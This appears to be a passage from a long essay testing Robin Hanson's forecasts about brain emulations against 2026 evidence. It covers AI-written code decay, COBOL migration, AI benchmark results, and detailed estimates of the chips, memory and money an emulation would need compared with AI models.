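In this model, variety delays the loss of work but can't prevent it. If designed AI keeps improving faster than emulations, m keeps growing, and the share shrinks towards zero whatever s is. Hanson's forecast of a gradual change fits this. The argument can support a human-derived share that lasts for many doublings, but a share that lasts indefinitely would require brain code to improve as fast as its rivals.

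He also noticed that dominant technologies, such as asphalt, tend to come from one or a few key innovations and to have something simple in common. He expected AI to be a slow accumulation of many specialized tools instead, and thought it crazy to assume that one team would find an insight that beat everyone else at nearly all mental work. No single team has such a lead today. But the leading companies all train large neural networks on a lot of data, and one such network can now write software, do research mathematics and operate a computer. In this respect, AI looks more like the dominant technologies he described than he expected.

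### Two polls from 2017

Hanson, in *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, describes two informal polls of his Twitter followers from August 2017. The first asked which current kind of software most software in the distant future would resemble. The second asked people to assume that all of it would resemble either the software in our brains or the software we write now, and to say which would win where. In the second poll, only a quarter expected brain-like software to lose badly. Respondents were pessimistic about brain-like software mainly because they expected entirely new kinds of software to appear.

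This surprised Hanson. People usually argue that other software has more reliable memory, fewer biases and better communication, and is easier to understand and modify. Familiar software already has those advantages, so the advantages can't explain why only unfamiliar software should win. He added that a new category of software starts at a disadvantage because nobody has yet invested in it or built other systems to work with it. He concluded that his followers had no specific reason to bet against brain code and simply believed that competition eventually changes everything.

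A poll of one economist's followers is weak evidence about the future, and Hanson doesn't claim otherwise. His interpretation is more interesting, but it is less reassuring for human-derived minds than he suggests, because their share falls just as far whether they lose to something new or something familiar. The followers may also have been right. Hanson mentions in passing that people also "train" software, but the second poll offered only software that people write, and trained networks have since become the main competitor.

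### A longer human legacy

In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, Hanson turns from who does the work to how much the future will resemble us. He imagines an older software engineer at Microsoft in 1990 who wants to influence the software of 2016. That engineer should hope Microsoft stays dominant, because new systems will then have to remain compatible with the old ones and will keep many of his design choices. If Apple's or Google's frameworks take over quickly, other people will redesign those systems from scratch. A young engineer with the same ambition should hope for the opposite, and someone who just wants good software should want frameworks to change neither too fast nor too slowly.

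Hanson sees human minds as a framework of this kind, with language, firms, law, trade and politics all fitted to them. If ordinary software takes over nearly all jobs before emulation arrives, engineers will copy whatever they understand about brains, but they don't understand much. By the time they understand more, so much may depend on other designs that switching isn't worthwhile.

Hanson argues that if emulations come first, they replace human workers almost at once and are cheaper, so designers rely on minds for more tasks than they otherwise would. Communication, work and government stay matched to human minds for longer, measured in doublings of the economy. Emulations also have a reason to take brain models apart and reuse the pieces, so later software inherits more features from brains. In an undated article, Hanson adds that a world of emulations would contain much more of what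 most people count as human value.

In a comment below the post, a reader asks what lasting influence horses had on transport, given that they came between walking and cars. Someone replies that horses' needs were so close to ours that people didn't have to change much to accommodate them. This could support Hanson's argument, because emulations would also have human needs and would keep human-shaped systems in use. But horses lost almost all of their work to engines within a few decades, even though the roads they had used remained. Emulations could similarly influence the design of later systems without keeping a share of the income.

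Since designed AI is arriving first, the world is closer to Hanson's less favorable scenario. But he didn't foresee how closely designed AI would fit human systems without containing any brain code. OpenAI's 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model filling in web forms, updating customer records and organizing schedules, all in software made for people. Companies want AI that works this way because they can use it without rebuilding the systems around it.

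So the future may inherit a lot from us even if emulations come late or never. This would do little for the human-derived share, because an AI that uses our forms and language isn't a human-derived mind. It may even lower the share, since Hanson counted a good fit with language, firms and law among the advantages of brain code, and such an AI might fit them well too.

### Trained networks are a third kind of code

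Hanson compared code that evolution produced with code that people write, but a trained neural network is neither. Before training starts, engineers choose how many adjustable connection strengths, called weights, the network will have, but no programmer decides what any particular weight is for. The training program then changes the weights a little at a time so that the network does better on its examples.

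By Hanson's reasoning about evolution, this process should produce integrated code. The network can't add new code for each new kind of problem, so it has to fit everything into a fixed number of weights, which rewards reusing the same structure for many purposes. The pressure is weaker than it was for brains, because a company can pay for a bigger network next time and training takes months instead of eons. But the resulting network is still dense, hard to divide into useful small parts, and good at many different things, which are the features of brain code that Hanson stressed.

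Hanson came close to this point when he told Smigrodzki that old statistical software would be as hard to decipher as any other kind. Smigrodzki's claim that brains work from a few principles and a lot of input is more plausible now, though not proven, because trained networks work roughly that way.

Networks also get some of the benefit of brain code indirectly. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6, an earlier model, lists publicly available internet data among the training material, and much of the internet is writing by people. Evolution's "enormous investment", as Hanson calls it, produced the minds of the people who wrote that text. A network can learn many of the results without copying the brain code itself. It will miss whatever people know but never write down, which an emulation would keep.

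Hanson's division of labor depends on artificial code being modular and narrow. If the main competitor to brain code is also large and integrated, designers have much less reason to reserve broad tasks for brains.

### Does code written by AI decay faster?

Hanson proposed a test of his theory. Evolution wrote the brain, brains write ordinary software, and ordinary software can write more software, which he calls "code-cubed". Because ordinary software is less integrated than a brain, the code it writes should be less integrated still. It can also write very fast and has plenty of empty memory, so it will tend to add new code instead of reorganizing the old. Hanson predicted that code-cubed would be even more modular than human-written code, worse organized, and quicker to rot.

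A programmer commenting on the essay agreed, citing code that a tool generates from a database's layout. When the layout changes, people rerun the tool instead of editing its output. This is a weak test, because regenerating the code takes so little effort that nobody has a reason to maintain it. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software by themselves, are a better test because people keep the code these agents write.

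*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents extend their own code. Each of its 36 problems starts with a small program and adds requirements in stages, with 196 stages across all the problems. At each stage, the agent sees what the program must do but not the tests, and it has to extend its earlier code without any memory of writing it. One problem starts with a search tool for Python files, then adds support for more languages, and then adds search by grammatical structure. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the program in the first stage makes the later stages harder.

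The benchmark measures decay by how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function f gets a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

A function's SLOC is its number of lines, and its cyclomatic complexity (CC) is the number of independent paths through it. Erosion is the fraction of total mass in functions with a CC above 10. A second measure, verbosity, is the fraction of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns.

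Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the histories of 473 human-written Python projects. It also grew about five times as fast per step in the agents' runs. In one run, a model's main function went from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The average cost of a stage more than doubled from start to finish. Telling the agents to avoid sloppy habits, or to plan first, made the code cleaner at the beginning, but in most cases it still decayed at about the same rate.

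The table adds newer results from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a public ranking on the same test.

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity | Stages fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human projects, average | 0.34 | 0.19 | not tested |
| Agents in the original study, average | 0.68 | 0.44 | at most 14.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.23 | 14.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, very high effort | 0.56 | 0.16 | 16.3% |

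With more effort, the newest model in the table is less verbose than the average human project, but its code is still much more eroded.

Hanson was right about the decay and the poor organization, at least in this setting, but wrong about modularity. The agents' code became less modular because they tended to put new logic into existing functions instead of dividing it among new ones. The comparison with humans isn't quite fair, because the agents started from nothing and added whole features without review, while many of the human projects were mature and had users who complained.

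A second experiment suggests that ugly code may matter less than broken code. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. They had agents attempt each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier changes and once from the agent's own. The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work.

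Almost all of the disadvantage came from mistakes already in the inherited code. Two-thirds of the agent-built starting points failed earlier tests, and in one example the agent copied its own faulty logic into the next task. When the inherited code passed every earlier test and didn't already complete the next task, agents did about as well or better on their own code as on the humans' code. So over two or three changes, working code from an agent isn't noticeably harder to build on than human code. But rot might take longer to appear, and half of these projects had under 1,750 lines.

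AI-written code looks better in real projects. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked for at least five months 648,959 lines of code that people and AI agents had added to 215 open-source projects. When they weighted each accepted contribution equally, an agent's line was about 17% less likely than a human's to change at any given moment (hazard ratio 0.83). When they weighted every line equally, they found no significant difference.

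The same researchers then tested how much such results depend on the method, because other studies had found that agents' code changes sooner or needs more bug fixes. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) ran the analysis in 88 ways. In nearly all of them, code from agents that a person supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than human code or about as long. Code from Devin, which works more independently, changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when the researchers treated every line as independent evidence, but in only 3 when they allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

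Long survival doesn't prove quality, since a line can also last because nobody uses it or dares to change it. But these results don't fit a simple rule that code written by code rots fastest. They fit Hanson's division of labor better, because people reviewed the agents' contributions before accepting them and made most of the later changes to the agents' code, so human brains were still maintaining the larger structure.

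### COBOL and the price of starting again

COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, shows how long an old framework can last. About 40% of banks still rely on it, according to an OpenAI figure in 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026). Nordqvist (2026), in *COBOL still runs critical business systems*, explains that decades of business rules and data links have grown up around the code, so replacing the whole system is much harder than replacing the language. This is the momentum Hanson describes, but it fits poorly with his theory of rot. COBOL systems are artificial code, and companies have kept them for decades in the stable, tangled, long-lasting work that he expected brain code to do best.

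Until recently, AI wasn't much help with old code. On *Legacy-Bench*, the software company Factory's test of coding in old languages, models passed between 16.9% and 42.5% of tasks, although the same models scored over 70% on standard coding tests. They did best at fixing old Java programs, whose error messages show what went wrong. Checking a translation is also hard. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (2025) notes that no general method can prove two programs equivalent, that expert review takes too long at industrial scale, and that models often lack knowledge of the IBM software used with COBOL.

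Newer results are much better. 24matins reports that by October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 97.9% on OpenAI's own test of converting COBOL programs into modern languages while keeping their exact behavior, including how they round decimals. OpenAI still recommends expert review and full testing before a bank uses the converted code.

Vals AI's *Code Migration*, an independent test from the same month, reports less favorable results. GPT-6.1 Sol passed about 65% of the hidden tests overall and 63.5% of those for modern languages, which implies roughly 70% on the COBOL part. The COBOL tasks include whole systems with batch jobs and stored records, which may explain some of the gap. The best model overall passed just under 70%. Among 120 translations between modern languages, only one model reproduced a program completely, and it did so six times.

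Companies are using the technology anyway. *Clps Successfully Modernizes 30-Year-Old Mortgage System of International Bank with AI* (2026), an announcement from the software firm Clps carried by China Money Network, describes a bank system of over 700,000 lines, a small part of it in COBOL, with no surviving documentation. Just over 20 developers replaced it in 16 months, while the conventional estimate was at least 80 developers and five years. The new system is longer, at about 985,000 lines. Java tends to be wordy, but Hanson would also expect longer code from a writer with plenty of space.

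On those figures, the work fell from 400 person-years to about 27, a factor of fifteen. Even if the new system wore out five times as fast as a conventional replacement, it would need only a third as much labor per year of service. Clps has an incentive to overstate its project's success, and the figures leave out the cost of running the AI, but the arithmetic shows the weakness in Hanson's argument, which is that slow decay is valuable only while rewriting is expensive.

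Investors and managers seem to have noticed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics* reports that IBM's shares fell 13% in a day in February 2026, when Anthropic described how its Claude Code tool could do much of the analysis that makes COBOL projects expensive. Cisco has since set out to replace nearly all of its old code within two years, with a tiny team and an unlimited AI budget, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026). Nobody knows yet how well the plan will work.

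Cheap rewriting could help emulations if they arrive late. By then, designed AI will hold most of the connected jobs, and being established will give it an advantage. The easier it is to replace an established system, the smaller that advantage becomes, and the more the choice depends on which mind does the job better or more cheaply.

### How general designed AI has become

Much of Hanson's case rested on the generality of human brains. He wrote that they were far more general than anything programmers could achieve with any amount of hardware or labor, and that this was why people still earned most of the wages.

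That gap has closed on tests with clear rules. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores and solves unfamiliar environments. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-3, says the model beat the human standard for efficiency on 96% of the levels and effectively matches people on the test.

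Professional work is harder to score, and the results are much lower. According to Snorkel AI's site, the best model passes 47.5% of the tasks on one test of long professional projects, 46% on legal work, 28% on manufacturing decisions that draw on scattered evidence, and 16% on building financial models in spreadsheets. The models often fail, but the site gives no human scores, so these results don't show whether people would do better.

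80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reaches a similar conclusion from more unusual experiments, including a real café and a shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Models still struggle with complex, messy work, and the podcast lists the nature of this gap among the four biggest open questions in forecasting human-level AI. Such work is close to what Hanson calls tangled, so his theory identified a real weakness, even if trained networks are more integrated than the code he had in mind.

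The weakness may come from how AI is trained rather than from the structure of its code. Companies can train AI on huge numbers of clean tasks because these are easy to mark automatically, whereas running a café gives slow and confusing feedback. If that is the cause, better simulations and more experience on the job could fix the weakness without any brain code.

Some gaps have closed very quickly. On OpenAI's test of writing database software in twenty programming languages, the average score rose from 26.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 87.4% for GPT-6 Astra. Designed AI could well take longer to learn messy work, but it would have to take more than twenty years for that work to still be open to emulations of particular people, even on Schons's optimistic dates. An emulation that arrives after designed AI has learned to run the café will have to compete mainly on price.

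## A 2026 estimate of what an emulation would cost to run

A 2026 memo on whether brain emulation will matter for the transition to advanced AI gives a detailed estimate of what an emulation would cost to run. It appeared online under the username djbinder. The account's biography matches Coefficient Giving's staff page for Damon Binder, a biosecurity researcher with a doctorate in physics, so he is almost certainly the author.

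Binder concludes that an emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much as a skilled human worker, and far more than an AI doing the same job. An AI model helped with the memo and wrote most of the appendices, but the arithmetic in them is simple enough to check. Binder focuses mainly on the first years of advanced AI and uses today's chips and prices, so the long run needs separate analysis.

### From synapses to chips

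How much computing an emulation needs depends on how much biological detail it must include, which nobody knows. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the 2008 roadmap gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. They analyze two versions of an emulation. The simpler one treats each neuron as a single point, as the fly model does. The more detailed one, which Binder uses, divides each neuron into five compartments with their own ion channels and lets each synapse weaken or strengthen briefly after use. A still more detailed model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron.

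The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so it takes 10,000 steps to simulate one second. In each step, a neuron requires about 345 operations and a synapse about 8. For a whole human brain, the operations per second are

neurons: 86 billion × 345 × 10,000 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷

synapses: 170 trillion × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹

The total is also about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, and synapses account for 98% of it. The H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, performs 67 trillion ordinary operations a second, so the emulation needs about 209,000 of them. The same chip is roughly fifteen times faster at multiplying large blocks of numbers, which is most of what AI models do, but brain models are too sparse and irregular to benefit. Zanichelli and colleagues thought a cluster like xAI's Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, could emulate a human brain. Binder objects that this comparison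 relies on the faster rate.

Moving the data is even harder than doing the arithmetic. If the program reads 16 bytes for every synapse at every step, it has to read 27 billion gigabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3,000 gigabytes a second, so the emulation would need about nine million chips, or 900,000 if clever organization cut the data traffic tenfold.

### Why memory becomes the limit

Nearly all of that work is wasted. Neurons in the cortex fire between one and five times a second on average, so in over 99.9% of updates no signal has reached the synapse. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a signal arrives. Between signals, the synapse's variables decay exponentially towards their resting values, so the program can calculate their current values in one step, however long the gap. This takes about 100 operations per signal. At one signal a second, a synapse needs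 100 operations a second instead of 80,000, which is 800 times fewer.

The simulation's total computation falls by much less, at most a factor of 44, because the neurons still need updating at every step. The synapses then need 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, but the neurons still need 3.0 × 10¹⁷. Chips also lose time fetching scattered data and passing signals to each other, and nobody has measured how much time they would lose in a cluster this big. Binder assumes a 25-fold reduction, with a range of 10 to 50.

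The model that Zanichelli and colleagues costed can't form lasting memories. Binder adds long-term plasticity, which roughly doubles the arithmetic, to 3 × 10¹⁹, and doubles the memory for each synapse to 32 bytes. Storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 (half precision) lets each chip work twice as fast. With the 25-fold saving, the arithmetic requires about 9,000 chips. Binder's appendix gives 5,000 because it counts half precision twice, once as fewer operations and once as faster chips. The error doesn't affect the final cost, since memory requires more chips than either figure.

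Even an idle synapse has to stay in the chips' fast memory. At 32 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses need just over 5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. Binder's main text gives 3 to 5 petabytes, which would fill 37,500 to 62,500 chips, but the final estimate is 10,000 to 40,000 chips. The lower numbers depend on compression, as the table shows.

| Compression | Memory | Chips at 80 gigabytes each | Binder's figure | Rent per hour at Binder's figure |
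|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 petabytes | 62,500 | about 60,000 | $120,000 |
| Half precision | 3.5 petabytes | 43,750 | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Half precision, moderate pruning | 2 petabytes | 25,000 | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Half precision, aggressive pruning | 1 petabyte | 12,500 | 10,000 | $20,000 |

Half precision saves only about a third of the memory because each synapse also stores the address of the neuron it leads to, which the program can't round off. Pruning means deleting the weakest synapses, about 40% of them in the moderate case and 70% in the aggressive one. Binder admits that nobody has shown this to be safe in a detailed brain model. Much of the brain's later learning might start at weak synapses, in which case a pruned emulation could pass every test on its first day but learn poorly afterward.

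Even the most expensive of Binder's final cases is a bit optimistic, because it assumes that the variables involved in learning also work at half precision. If they don't, the emulation needs about 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 chips. So 12,500 to 62,500 would be a fairer range than 10,000 to 40,000, though this makes little difference to a gap of several hundredfold.

The American supercomputer El Capitan provides a rough check on Binder's estimate. It has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for the whole model without compression. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a leading supercomputer at $600 million, or about $14,000 an hour over five years of constant use, before electricity and staff. This is less than Binder's estimate but not wildly different.

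### What an hour of work costs

Binder's central case uses 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, or $40,000 an hour. Running one emulation continuously for a year would cost $350 million. The emulation would run at one to five times human speed, so an hour of its own time would cost between $8,000 and $40,000. A senior knowledge worker costs about $200 an hour.

The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, if each copy needs 8 to 16 chips. Future models may be bigger, but even at 100 chips each, the chips could run 200 copies. Binder also estimates that a 2,000-word memo would cost a few cents with an AI model and about a million times as much with an emulation, which would need several hours at $40,000 an hour. That comparison exaggerates the gap, because a few cents' worth of text is seldom as good as what an expert writes in an afternoon, and a model that plans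 and checks its work produces far more text than the final memo contains.

There would also be very few emulations. Binder uses a forecast that the world's AI chips will equal 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If all of those chips ran emulations, there would be 2,000, and one percent of the chips would run 20.

These costs also assume much better software than exists now. At $2 an hour per chip, the slow human-scale simulation at Fudan University would cost about $3.4 million per hour of simulated time, which is 80 to 400 times Binder's estimate, even though it uses simpler neurons.

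### Why this conflicts with Hanson's speeds

Every chip has to finish one step of the simulation before any can begin the next. A step can take up to 100 microseconds at human speed, and up to 100 ÷ N microseconds at N times human speed. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about 9 for everything else. At ten times, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short to update all the neurons.

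Hanson's typical emulation runs a thousand times faster than a human, so each step would have to finish in a tenth of a microsecond. Adding chips would speed up the arithmetic, since each would handle fewer neurons, but it wouldn't speed up the messages between chips. Binder estimates that a single round trip over the network takes about a microsecond. Even light travels only 30 meters in a tenth of a microsecond, which is less than the length of a large data center.

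Binder may be slightly too strict about this. Most signals in a real brain take around a millisecond to get from one neuron to the next, so the chips could exchange messages every ten steps or so instead of at every step. At a thousand times human speed, they would have about one microsecond per exchange, which is just enough for the round trip. Somebody willing to pay for the extra chips might reach a hundred times human speed or more, but a thousand would probably need a much more compact machine than a hall full of H100s.

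Running an emulation at half speed saves almost nothing, because memory sets the number of chips and an emulation takes up the same memory at any speed. Hanson's expectation that the price of an emulation rises in proportion to its speed therefore fails at low speeds. An emulation short of money should pause instead of slowing down. At ordinary cloud prices of about $20 per terabyte a month, storing its 5 petabytes costs $1.2 million a year, around 300 times less than running it.

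If emulations can run at no more than five times human speed, they would experience Hanson's ten-month era as about four years rather than 830, which is too short for new religions to develop. Monthly doubling doesn't depend on speed, because it comes from adding workers quickly. But those workers must be cheap enough to be worth adding, and at Binder's prices no employer would want a second copy.

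### One scan, many copies

An emulation's price includes the cost of making it as well as the cost of running it. Spread over all the work that its copies do, this gives

cost per hour of work = F ÷ (n × h) + c ÷ s

Here F is the one-off cost, n is the number of copies, h is the number of hours each copy works, c is the hourly rent for its chips, and s is its speed relative to a human's.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty of the best electron microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain. A human brain is 2,400 times bigger, so scanning one would take around 190,000 microscope-years. Binder estimates this one-off cost at roughly $100 billion, though it could be several times that at the high end of the quoted range for equipment and maintenance.

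Expansion microscopy may be much cheaper. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells to at least 16 times its original width, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses. In its best demonstration so far, the method imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimeter in 6.5 hours. At that pace, scanning a human brain would take 900,000 microscope-years. Faster optics exist, but their resolution is not yet high enough. If engineers can combine them with the swelling method, a scan would take about 16,000 microscope-years and cost perhaps $4 billion.

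Tracing the neurons used to look like the most expensive part. Schons cites a Wellcome Trust estimate for a mouse brain of $200 to $300 million for imaging and $7 to $21 billion for people to correct the tracing. Advanced AI should remove most of the correction cost. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, the total cost per neuron is heading towards about $1 by 2030. At that rate, a human brain project would cost around $100 billion.

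Researchers would also have to discover the rules by which synapses change. Binder imagines growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them, and chemically fixing them at different moments to see what has changed. A million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many are necessary. Most of this work would only have to be done once, not for each person, because people differ more in their wiring than in how their synapses change.

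Suppose these one-off costs total $10 billion for one person. If a thousand copies each work 10,000 hours, that adds $1,000 to each hour of work. With a million copies, it adds $1. The chip rent per hour of work stays the same, so it becomes almost the whole cost as the number of copies grows.

Cheap copying is Hanson's strongest reason for expecting emulations to displace human workers, but it gives them no advantage over AI. AI developers pay for training once and can then run as many copies as they have chips for. With enough copies, the one-off cost per copy is close to zero for both, leaving the cost of renting hardware to do a given amount of work.

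The work on the scan also affects when emulations arrive. Binder thinks they will probably take more than a year after human-level AI, and that six months is very optimistic. Emulation research could finish within a few months if it kept pace with an economy doubling every month, but that assumption is generous. Neurons in a dish take one to three months to mature, and researchers would want to test the method on a mouse before destroying a human brain. If the economy did double every month, it would be at least 64 times bigger when emulations arrived than when AI reached human level, and perhaps thousands of times bigger.

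### Cheaper hardware helps both sides

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, while 20,000 H100s use about 14 million watts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the brain's electricity would cost a fifth of a cent an hour, so $40,000 an hour is not a physical minimum for an emulation. Most of the cost comes from simulating a brain on chips that weren't designed for it.

Hardware designed for the purpose would do better. Neuromorphic chips keep memory next to the circuits that use it and stay idle until a signal arrives. Intel's Hala Point system, from 2024, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, though they are much simpler than those in Binder's model. Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take about 75 of these systems, and matching the number of synapses would take over 1,300.

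Ordinary progress may close the cost gap with human workers anyway. Between 2004 and El Capitan, the memory of leading supercomputers grew about 540-fold, doubling roughly every 2.2 years. If the price of memory fell that quickly, a 40-fold gap would close in about 12 years and a 200-fold gap in about 17. These estimates are somewhat optimistic because some of the growth came from building bigger machines. Still, even Schons's hopeful dates put the first human brain model no earlier than the late 2040s, and by then an emulation could easily be cheaper than a person, so this part of Binder's conclusion is unlikely to last.

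Cheaper chips lower the cost of AI as well as emulations, so they don't by themselves make emulations more competitive. If anything, the trend favors AI. Over the same twenty years, the arithmetic speed of leading supercomputers grew about 42,400-fold, nearly 80 times as much as their memory, and an emulation needs memory most. AI models also need a lot of memory, so this advantage may be modest. Neuromorphic hardware would narrow the cost gap if it helped brain models more than AI. But engineers would then have a strong reason to redesign AI to use it, and they can change an AI's architecture far more freely than a person's brain.

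### Carlsmith's estimate measures something else

Binder's emulation needs several hundred thousand trillion operations a second. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a central estimate of only a thousand trillion (10¹⁵) for matching the brain. At that rate, a single H100, which rents for $2 an hour, might be enough if the software could use the chip's faster mode.

Carlsmith used four methods, which *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes. One adds up the computation in neurons and synapses. Another takes a brain region whose job is understood and asks how much computing a machine needs for the same job. A third uses the amount of communication inside the brain. The last starts from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase a bit, which at body temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A 20-watt brain can erase at most

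20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

so it can't perform more operations than that if each one erases at least a bit. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* summarizes the results as a range from about 10¹⁵ to 10²¹. The top of that range comes from the energy method and is best read as a ceiling, since real neurons spend far more than the minimum on each signal.

Other estimates vary similarly. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, centred on 10¹⁶, but presents this as a unit of comparison, not the power needed to reproduce a mind. Ray Kurzweil drew the same distinction in 2005. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) reports that he estimated 10¹⁹ calculations a second for emulating a brain's parts and 10¹⁶ for doing the same job with simpler models of brain regions. The higher figure is close to Binder's starting point.

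So the low estimates are for a program that does what a brain does, by any method that works. They don't show that anyone can run a particular person that cheaply. A program that matches the brain at 10¹⁵ operations a second might well be designed AI. The low estimates also cover only arithmetic, while memory determines Binder's price. Storing a petabyte of synapses would take 12,500 chips even if the arithmetic were free.

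### Distilling a person

Distillation is one way an emulation might get closer to the low figure. Engineers train a smaller network to imitate a large model, as AI companies already do to make cheaper versions of their models. Here the large model would be the emulation, and the smaller network might run on a handful of chips.

How well it would work depends on what data the smaller network can learn from. If the brain divides neatly into regions, engineers could quickly collect a huge amount of data by recording every signal entering and leaving each region, then train a replacement for each one. If they can use only what the emulation says and does, they would get far less information per hour and have to run the expensive emulation for much longer.

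Binder guesses that imitating a person's next few seconds would be affordable. Imitating how their beliefs and memories change over years is harder, because the training data may have to include years of the emulation's life. At Binder's prices, each year that an emulation experiences costs between $70 million and $350 million. Many people would also consider it wrong to put somebody through those years mainly to collect data.

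The result also might not be the same person. A network trained only on behavior has the same problem as the language model trained on a diary. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that a diary holds much less information than the brain that wrote it, so many different minds could have produced the same text. Years of recorded behavior would greatly narrow the possibilities, but the network could still go wrong in situations that were never recorded. That would probably matter to the original's family, though perhaps not to customers who hired the original for tax advice.

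A network trained region by region keeps some of the brain's internal organization, which might be enough for it to count as a human-derived mind. A behavioral copy would have a person's manner and opinions but an architecture that engineers designed, so it would count as designed AI. This is a problem for human-derived minds, because the cheapest form of distillation is likely to keep the least of the brain.

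### Are brains an expensive way to do mental work?

Binder argues that even distilled emulations are unlikely ever to compete with AI, because brains are far from the cheapest way to do mental work. Evolution had to build with living cells, whose signals travel slowly and whose learning rules depend on chemistry, but engineers don't have these limits. This is a good reason to think cheaper designs exist, but it doesn't tell us how much cheaper they are.

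Binder also points out that much of the brain does things that don't help with abstract thought. The cerebellum, for example, contains most of the brain's neurons and mainly coordinates movement. Removing it would save less than one might expect from its neuron count, because the cortex has most of the synapses and so would need most of the memory.

Another claim is that the brain has too many connections for the amount it learns. A thirty-year-old has lived for about 950 million seconds and has 170 trillion synapses, or roughly 180,000 for every second of experience. Running that many does look wasteful, but they could be part of the reason people learn so much from a few examples. A brain might be expensive to run but need few examples to learn a job, which would help where experience is scarce. The advantage would be small in jobs with many workers, because an AI, like an emulation, has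 to learn the job only once before its developers copy it.

The best evidence for Binder's claim is that AI models already solve research-level mathematics. At Binder's figure of 8 to 16 chips per copy, a leading model uses a thousandth of the chips that an emulation needs. Its chips provide roughly 10¹⁶ operations a second, about the middle of the estimates for a brain. Running a brain on chips is therefore already an expensive way to do work with clear rules.

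Whether AI would outcompete emulations at messy work is still an open question, because AI does such work badly at any price. Binder argues that AI is unlikely to stop improving at just the point where it can help build emulations. That seems right, because brain emulation is itself long, messy work, with experiments that fail for unclear reasons. An AI that could take over most of it could probably also manage a café.

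Hanson's argument from variety can be used to estimate how much a price gap like this matters. Suppose that one copy of an AI does about as much in an hour as an emulation does, so that AI is on average a thousand times cheaper. Measured in factors of ten, its average advantage, m, is then 3. If the advantage typically varies tenfold from task to task (s = 1), emulations keep about 0.1% of the work. To keep 16%, they would need s = 3, which would mean that AI was a million times cheaper at some common tasks and no cheaper at others. That is possible, since some customers may insist on a particular person, but it seems unlikely for ordinary jobs.

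Emulations that lost their work could keep running if they had enough capital. At today's prices, an emulation living on a 5% return would need $7 billion. If the price fell ten-thousandfold, it would need $700,000, which many homeowners already have. For emulations that have to work to pay for their computing, cheaper chips give no advantage over AI, and simplifying the brain may not preserve the person. They could still compete by getting more done per hour, which would require making the emulated brain more intelligent.

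## Making an emulated brain more intelligent without losing the person

An emulation would need a much better brain to make up for costing about a thousand times as much to run as an AI model. Because an emulation is a file, engineers can edit a copy, test it and go back to the old version if the edit fails, which surgeons can't do with a living brain.

The smallest change is to run the same brain faster. Larger changes add memory, adjust the brain's chemistry, add neurons or alter how it learns, and the largest would redesign the whole architecture. Larger changes could raise performance further, but they are also more likely to make the brain malfunction or turn the emulation into a different person.

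### Speed and memory

Running the emulation faster is the safest change. If every simulated neuron and synapse speeds up by the same factor, the emulation has the same thoughts it would have had anyway, only sooner. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's analysis of what might happen once machines outthink people, doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence. Most problems would come from interacting with a world that now seems slower. At a thousand times human speed, a second would seem to last about 17 minutes, and circuits that learn by linking events a second apart might no longer link them. On today's chips, though, Binder's limit would hold the emulation to about five times human speed.

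More memory could mean attaching a module with a searchable record of everything the emulation has seen, which would leave the brain itself unchanged. It could also mean storing more in the brain, by adding synapses or making existing ones hold their strength for longer. An emulation with such a memory might learn a tax code in one reading. But forgetting is also useful, since remembering every parking space you have used makes it harder to find the car today.

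### Tuning the chemistry

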